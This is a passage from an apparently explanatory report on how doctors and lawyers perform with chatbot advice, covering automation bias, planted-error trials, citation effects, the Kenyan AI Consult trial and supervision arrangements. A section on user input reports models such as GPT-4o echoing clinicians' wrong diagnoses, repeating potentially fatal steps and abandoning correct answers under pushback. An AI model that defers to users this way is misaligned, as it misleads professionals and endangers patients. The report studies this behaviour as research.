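Flagging patients for a closer look is promising too, but false alarms could be a burden. Nearly three-quarters of the patients in the NHS study had a medication problem, because the researchers had chosen many at high risk. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had one, a model with the same accuracy would flag all 100 affected patients in every 1,000, along with about 152 without a problem. Sixty percent of its alerts would be false, and a pharmacist might start to ignore them.

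Relying on a chatbot to decide what to do about the problem is riskier, especially for patients with several illnesses, who are also the patients a busy doctor would most like help with. In the NHS study, the model's average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on four medicines or fewer, and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

The riskiest use of a chatbot is probably relying on it when it says a patient can wait to seek care. If it wrongly sends someone to the hospital, a doctor there can correct the mistake within hours, but a patient wrongly told to stay at home may not see a professional until she is much sicker.

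## Whether professionals notice when the answer is wrong

A chatbot that makes a severe error in 3% of cases would do little harm if doctors caught nearly all of those errors. In experiments, doctors miss many errors, although most of these experiments make errors far more common than they are in practice.

Some of the evidence comes from simpler systems than chatbots. In a 2023 paper in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the mammograms right. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced got only about 20% right, and the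 most experienced about 46%.

Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of harm in the clinic. A chatbot's answer also differs from a bare rating because it comes with reasons, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, April 2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians notice a chatbot's errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors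 in three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity that did not appear in the case. A doctor could have caught this error by comparing the advice with the case.

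Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. Doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably wider among those who read the bad advice.

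However, the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice and had no group working without a chatbot. It therefore can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help. If doctors working without ChatGPT would also have scored 62% on those three cases, the flawed advice left them no worse off.

An earlier American experiment did have such a baseline, though it tested a program that read chest X-rays. Bihorac reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed systematically biased AI predictions to 457 clinicians who were diagnosing acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with these predictions than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

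Half the cases in Qazi's trial contained errors, which is also a much higher share than a doctor would normally see. A doctor who catches one planted error may examine the remaining advice more closely, while one who hasn't seen an error for a month may stop checking. The trial could therefore understate how often doctors miss a rare error. It certainly overstates the effect on their average performance. If 3% of a chatbot's answers contained errors like these, a loss of 23 points on those cases would lower a doctor's average score by about 0.7 points.

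The trial can't show whether AI training made a difference, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), by an American physician, concludes from the trial that the training made no difference.

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher, which is a problem for proportionate checking because it depends on people looking harder where an error would do more damage. Experienced doctors might have found more, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Doctors have similarly missed errors in chatbot drafts of their messages to patients.

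*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the 72 physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. To produce each rating, the researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

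This suggests the doctors knew enough to catch some of the errors once something drew their attention to them. But they may also have deferred to the traffic light, much as others deferred to ChatGPT. If so, the cue would fail whenever the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

In an experiment that Chanda and colleagues published in August 2026, dermatology physicians became more accurate overall with CORA, a chatbot that cites its sources. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. But when CORA was wrong, the physicians gave up about a third of their own right answers.

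Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and finally kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of the answers were wrong. The results depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
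|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but almost never when no citation seemed to support it.

The physicians were reasonable to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would settle the question, and the physicians did not reliably distinguish these passages from ones that contained it.

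The bottom row of the table shows that physicians rejected 23 wrong answers but also failed to accept 33 right ones. Such under-reliance also occurs outside dermatology. In Kenya, clinicians have ignored valid alerts from a chatbot-based system.

The right-hand column covers only 48 decisions. The true share of physicians who resist a wrong answer is plausibly between 17% and 53% when the answer appears to have support, and between 79% and 100% when it doesn't. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

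Its cause is uncertain too, because the researchers did not decide which answers would have convincing citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the passages generously. Some questions may also have had a tempting wrong answer that made both the citation and CORA's choice look better. To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with citations that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and with no citations. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people said they trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. That result makes a direct effect of citations more plausible, but the participants were not experts, and the researchers did not measure their decisions.

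Every physician answered alone first, so some of the corrections may have come from thinking about the question again. Committing to an answer may also have made them more resistant to CORA than a doctor who opens a chatbot before forming a view.

CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025 that a hospital can run on its own computers. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether doctors would find the remaining ones easier or harder to reject. Doctors also weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiment tested their judgment, not their ability to verify answers. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks that CORA cited, and a product that displays the name of a famous journal might be even more persuasive.

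### Explanations and live suggestions

Some developers hope that a chatbot that shows its reasoning will be easier to catch out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms:

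| Form of the advice | GPT-4's first choice was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that, since radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost none. They were also about as likely to follow the advice when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

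Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. In the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step form had no significant advantage. But those cases exclude the ones where the AI's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favored the step-by-step form. Seeing the reasoning may well help doctors accept good advice, but probably by less than 12 points.

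The ranked list did surprisingly badly. The radiologists mostly gave GPT-4's first diagnosis, even when it was wrong. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, where it could in principle have reminded them of a possibility they had not considered.

But a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI might have made that mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure the AI's influence in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and updated its suggested diagnoses. In a randomly chosen part of the consultations, the assistant ran but the doctor could not see it.

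When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference is an estimate of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers had also chosen difficult cases, and at least one of them is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. As the 38.8% suggests, a difficult case can mislead a doctor and a language model in the same way without either influencing the other, so an experiment that counts every match as deference will overstate how often doctors defer.

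Experience seems to help doctors resist wrong answers from AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians did much better when the AI made mistakes. Explaining the findings, Xu said that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as evidence. This fits the mammography results and supports the teachers who want students to learn the work first.

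In the same research, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more. But answering first may not make them more accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that grew less reliable. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and the other saw it straight away. Bihorac reports that judging first did not improve overall accuracy among the 48 physicians. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor who defers less may reject good advice as well as bad.

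### How the user's error becomes the chatbot's

The error can also start with the doctor rather than with the chatbot. A language model computes its answer from the text it receives, so naming a diagnosis in the question makes that diagnosis more likely to appear in the reply. Training that rewards replies people like can strengthen this effect, since people tend to like agreement. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarizes a recent JAMA Internal Medicine paper which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

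An invented example shows why. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20% of cases, a chatbot is wrong in 15%, and their errors are unrelated. Suppose also that if she tells the chatbot her diagnosis first, its error rate falls to 5% when she is right but rises to 45% when she is wrong.

| Out of 100 cases | Chatbot doesn't know her diagnosis | Chatbot knows her diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 76 |
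| Doctor wrong, chatbot right | 17 | 11 |
| Doctor right, chatbot wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 9 |

When she tells the chatbot her answer, it can correct her in only 11 cases instead of 17. A test of the chatbot's accuracy would still make telling it look like a good idea, because it is right in 87 cases instead of 85. Its agreement is also weaker evidence that she is right. If the two always make the same mistake when both are wrong, she will be wrong in about 11% of the cases where the chatbot agrees with her, compared with about 4% before.

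The rise in the example is about as large as the effect that *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports for GPT-4o. The team, mostly from Stanford and Microsoft, tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again, along with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

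When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Models have improved since, so a doctor using a current one with reasoning switched on can probably expect a smaller drop than the 5.4-point average.

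The misleading notes also included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might order, some of which clinicians had judged potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. A doctor who sees her own plan in the reply may take it as independent confirmation.

Bihorac describes a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in which physicians worked with an AI on written cases. When the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all of them 48% of the time. When it answered first, the two lists overlapped completely 3% of the time.

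Arguing with a chatbot is not a reliable way to find out who is right. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician challenge each model's diagnosis. When GPT-4o's diagnosis was wrong, it always accepted the clinician's correction. But it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 were harder to persuade, whether the clinician was right or wrong. They gave up a correct diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a correction only about 27% of the time.

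The researchers tried a simple remedy that worked fairly well, which was to add a statement to the clinician's notes saying she was not confident in her reasoning. With this statement, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

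Patients can mislead a chatbot too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient described the illness neutrally in one version, while in the other she was convinced of a wrong explanation and emphasized whatever fit it. The researchers designed the biased patient to still mention the facts that contradicted her explanation. Compared with the neutral version, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39 for GPT-3.5, which dropped to 25%, no better than guessing among the four options.

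Zuo and colleagues also point out that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is weak evidence by itself, because each question had only three wrong options, and random errors would match her belief about a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is much stronger evidence. All six models are old, and the patient held her theory more firmly than many real people would.

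Telling these models to watch for bias helped only slightly and inconsistently. Accuracy recovered much more when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis. Some of that gain may come from o1-mini's greater ability, since it read the same biased conversation.

Mistakes written in professional language may be especially likely to mislead chatbots. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a test of 20 models, which accepted false medical information more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media conversations. An error in a patient's chart could therefore influence a chatbot's answer even if the doctor asks a neutral question.

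In a JAMA Internal Medicine review that Bihorac describes, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form their own assessment before they consult AI. There is evidence that a doctor's diagnosis can mislead the chatbot, so a doctor can write hers down and give the chatbot only the findings. The two opinions then stay independent until she compares them. She still has to choose which findings to include, and she may unintentionally leave out one that doesn't fit her diagnosis.

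### What carries over to lawyers and judges

All of these experiments concern medicine, so their percentages should not be applied to lawyers or judges. The trials with law students described earlier measured the quality of the students' work, not how often they rejected a wrong answer. The sanctions cases can't be used to estimate that rate either, because they leave out lawyers who noticed a false quotation in time.

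Lawyers may do better than the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who had 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions and could not consult other sources. A lawyer usually has longer, and she can read the full case that a chatbot cites. But the chatbot may cite a real case on the right topic that doesn't establish the point, which is the legal equivalent of the citations that misled the physicians. Recognizing this may take her much longer in a 40-page opinion than in a highlighted passage.

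A question that steers the chatbot toward a wrong answer may be a greater danger in law than in medicine, because lawyers often start from the answer they want. A landlord's lawyer might ask for authority that her client can keep a deposit, which is a fair request when she is writing a brief. If she asks the same question when deciding whether to advise him to settle, the chatbot may give her the best arguments for his side and omit the statute that defeats them. A judge who copies one party's account of the dispute into a chatbot could get a similarly one-sided answer.

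The medical results also depend on knowing which answer was right. Two good lawyers can disagree about how a court will rule, so a lawyer who abandons her first view has not necessarily made a mistake. In a useful experiment, researchers would plant errors that experts agree are errors, such as an overruled case or a real decision that doesn't support the point it is cited for, in a small share of research memos. The lawyers would have their ordinary databases and a realistic deadline, and a comparison group would do the research without a chatbot. The researchers would count the planted errors the lawyers left in and the sound authorities they wrongly removed.

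## Whether a person with a chatbot does better than either alone

A doctor can miss some of a chatbot's errors and still do better with it than without it, as long as the chatbot corrects more of her mistakes than it causes. In most medical experiments, doctors do better with a chatbot's help, though usually not by much. On written cases, doctors using a chatbot rarely do better than the chatbot alone.

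### Trials on written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in December 2023 to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had used GPT-4.

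The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly range from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it. That estimate is rough (the plausible range is 2 to 30 points) because it comes from three runs through six cases.

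The physicians had access to a system that could produce much better answers than theirs, but using it barely improved their answers. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told The New York Times that only a fraction of the doctors realized they could paste in the entire case. His colleague Adam Rodman thought that doctors also dismissed GPT-4 when it disagreed with them.

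In a second trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients, for example whether to start a treatment or what to tell the family. This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which could account for some of the gain. Bokov and colleagues note that the physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. A chatbot may be more useful for management than for diagnosis because a good plan has many parts, and a doctor can add a missing part without admitting that the rest was wrong.

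In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the diagnostic cases from 2023 but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. They instructed it to analyze each case independently, compare its conclusions with the doctor's, and criticize both. Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then consulted GPT-4 and revised.

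| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% in both lower rows is the score of the group that consulted GPT-4 second, before they consulted it. The 10-point gain for seeing the AI first therefore comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups. The 7-point gain for seeing it second comes from comparing the same people before and after, so it includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without the AI.

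Overall scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree between physicians who saw the AI first and those who consulted it second. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, those who saw it first scored about 9 points higher. This result doesn't fit well with the advice to form one's own view first. But GPT-4 was better than the physicians at these cases, so those who relied on it more would be expected to score higher. Had it been worse, relying on it more would have lowered their scores. Even with the better GPT-4, among physicians who consulted it second, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

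### Why the second diagnostic trial went better

Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned workflow for the improvement. The cases and scoring were the same in both trials, and both the unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone scored about the same as before, so a better model can't explain it. In the new procedure, a facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the full case, which removed the most obvious way to misuse the tool. The system was also designed to show where its conclusions differed from the physicians', automatically for those who answered first and on request for those who saw the AI's conclusions first.

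But the physicians in the two trials also differed. In the first, 16% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 39% in the second, and that experience may matter. In the first trial, physicians who already used such tools more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 while the others gained nothing, although the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. To find out how much the workflow contributed, researchers would have to randomly assign similar physicians to the custom system or to plain ChatGPT.

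### The Kenyan trial

Written cases can't show whether a tool affects patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot-based tool with real patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The staff there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o. It read the patient's record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could ignore the signal.

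The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They called patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

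Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favors the tool and, because failures were rare, means about 23% fewer of them. The plausible range ran from 45% fewer failures to 8% more (odds ratios of 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

It looks strange that the tool's patients did slightly worse in the raw figures and better in the adjusted ones. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

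| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. In the Kenyan trial, the largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another clinic had 90 and 585. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between individual officers. They don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is the uneven spread of patients.

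The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares like with like and the researchers had planned the analysis. It is still only an estimate, based on about 200 failures. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These were a small share of the patients, but they could change the result if many of them had gotten worse.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had optimistically planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so better decisions make little measurable difference to them. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect an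 effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

The clearest gain was in the records. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, their treatment plans and the completeness of their notes. However, they could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The officers' actions changed less. Among patients with a fever, they handled antibiotics correctly 42% of the time with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, and running the model cost 4 cents.

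### Good alerts that clinicians didn't follow

The effect may have been small partly because officers often didn't do what the tool suggested. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases.

This is some of the best evidence of under-reliance in real care. Most of the unjustified decisions can't have come from following bad alerts. Even if every decision to follow an alert fully was unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 decisions to follow one partly or not at all were unjustified too. Doctors in the planted-error experiments trusted a chatbot too much, but bad advice was much rarer here, where the panel judged only about 4% of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

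Still, an officer may have had reasons that the panel couldn't see in the record, such as a patient who refused a test or couldn't pay for a drug. An officer who followed only part of an alert may also have dealt with its most important point.

An earlier study at the same company's clinics suggests that people can learn to use the alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told officers how they ranked at resolving alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without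 it.

Outside physicians rated a sample of the visits. After the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool than among those without it. In the month before, they had found only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily have been chance. The officers with the tool also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%.

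Both this study and the later trial found better records, and neither found a clear benefit to patients, although this study's results sound much better. Among its patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. More than 60% of patients didn't answer. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, co-wrote it and chose the physicians who rated the visits. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

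The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. It started four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. A clinic that wants the benefits seen in the earlier study should probably plan for the coaching as well as the software.

### Trials in law

Legal researchers have mostly tested students and have rarely measured how the AI would have done alone. The most informative study is *AI-Powered Lawyering* by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), the trial mentioned earlier of 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan. The students were given six tasks, such as analyzing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. Each did some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, some with Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources), and some without AI.

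Both tools improved the quality of the work and saved time. The researchers combined quality and time into a measure of productivity, which rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but left more invented material in their work. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

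A firm comparing the two tools by productivity alone could easily have preferred o1-preview. But graders can give a memo high marks for analysis even if it cites a nonexistent case, which a judge would not do. Both tools are now old, and newer ones invent far fewer sources, so the difference in quality is probably more relevant today than the difference in invented sources.

An older experiment resembles the first medical trial. In 2023, Choi and Schwarcz let law students use GPT-4 on exam questions. The weakest students improved a great deal, while the strongest did worse. GPT-4 alone, with carefully written prompts, outscored the average student who had access to it.

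There is much less evidence on practicing lawyers. In a 2024 field study, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid workers access to GPT-4, and about 90% of them said it made them more productive. Nobody graded their work against that of colleagues without it, and people can feel productive without noticing their mistakes. Vals AI's 2025 comparison did test practicing lawyers, but only without AI. A similar test would need to add a group of lawyers using a chatbot to show whether they do better than lawyers or chatbots alone.

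### What the meta-analyses add

The best-known meta-analysis on this question, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI on all sorts of tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did better when people were creating something, such as a text, than when they were choosing between options, though only about one result in ten concerned creative work. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots.

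Analyses limited to doctors using language models all find a small benefit. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. With that improvement, an average physician would do better than about 58% of physicians without AI, instead of 50%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, were more cautious. In the two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, doctors using a language model scored about 5 points higher. But they calculated that a new study could find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital can't predict from this result whether a model would help its doctors. Doctors using a model didn't save time overall, and they did not always do better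 than the AI alone. For images, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, also found that physicians were more accurate with a model's help, but the evidence on the models alone was mixed.

These averages come from only a few studies. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 studies of language models in medicine published up to September 2025. Wang and colleagues, who searched up to June 2025, found ten that met their criteria for comparing clinicians with and without a model. Journals may also be more willing to publish a trial in which the AI helped.

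### When the combination helps

The RAIR and RSR ratios make it possible to work out when a person with a chatbot will beat both. As before, let *a* be the percentage of questions on which only the AI is right at first, and *b* the percentage on which only the person is. Assume that when both are right, the person keeps the answer. She does better with the AI than alone if

$$\text{RAIR} \times a > (1 - \text{RSR}) \times b$$

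and she does better than the AI alone if

$$\text{RSR} \times b > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times a$$

With a good chatbot, the first condition is easy to meet and the second is hard, because *a* is much larger than *b*. Suppose only the AI is right on 20% of questions and only the person is right on 2%. Even if she rejects all of the AI's wrong answers, she has to accept more than 90% of its valid corrections to do better than the AI alone.

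The dermatology physicians who used CORA met only the first condition. Their accuracy rose to 82.6% with its help, but the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the same decisions. The physicians rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 decisions where their own was wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 31 where CORA was wrong.

This explains the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, and it suggests that people will find it harder to improve on AI models as the models get better. Epocrates describes a forecast by four authors who think that, for some mental tasks, AI alone may soon outperform physicians who use AI. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care.

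But in these experiments, the person and the AI had the same information. A doctor in a clinic has also examined the patient, and a lawyer may know that her client can't afford a trial or that a witness is unreliable. Such knowledge raises *b*, because it lets the person be right where the AI is wrong. The person can also share it with the AI. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Physicians' input can also mislead a model, as the experiments with wrong diagnoses showed.

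In many tasks the AI can't do the whole job alone. Someone had to examine the patients in Nairobi and write up the cases that GPT-4 solved so well in the American trials. For those tasks, a clinic or firm mainly needs to know whether its staff do better with the tool than without it. They are most likely to do better if the tool is better than they are at part of the work, receives the whole case, and advises them before they act. In Penda's early tests, advice that arrived once the patient was on the way to the pharmacy came too late, because officers had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

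## Which forms of supervision catch errors in drafted work

In the Kenyan clinics, an officer did the work and the software commented on it. Many tools now work the other way around. A chatbot drafts the reply to a patient, the visit note or the brief, and a professional has to find what is wrong with it. Clinics and law firms can organize the checking in several ways, and each lets different errors through:

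| Arrangement | Who does what, in order | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and sign | The AI drafts, then the professional edits and signs | The draft reads well, and she doesn't notice what it leaves out |
| Professional first | The professional decides or writes, then the AI comments | The AI misses her mistake, or talks her out of a right answer |
| Background alert | The professional works, and the AI interrupts if it detects a problem | No alert appears, or she ignores it |
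| Source check | One person drafts, a second opens the sources, and a third signs | The checker confirms that a source exists but not that it supports the point |
| Later review | The work goes out, and a senior reads a batch afterward | The harm comes before the review, or the batch doesn't include the error |

### Drafted replies to patients

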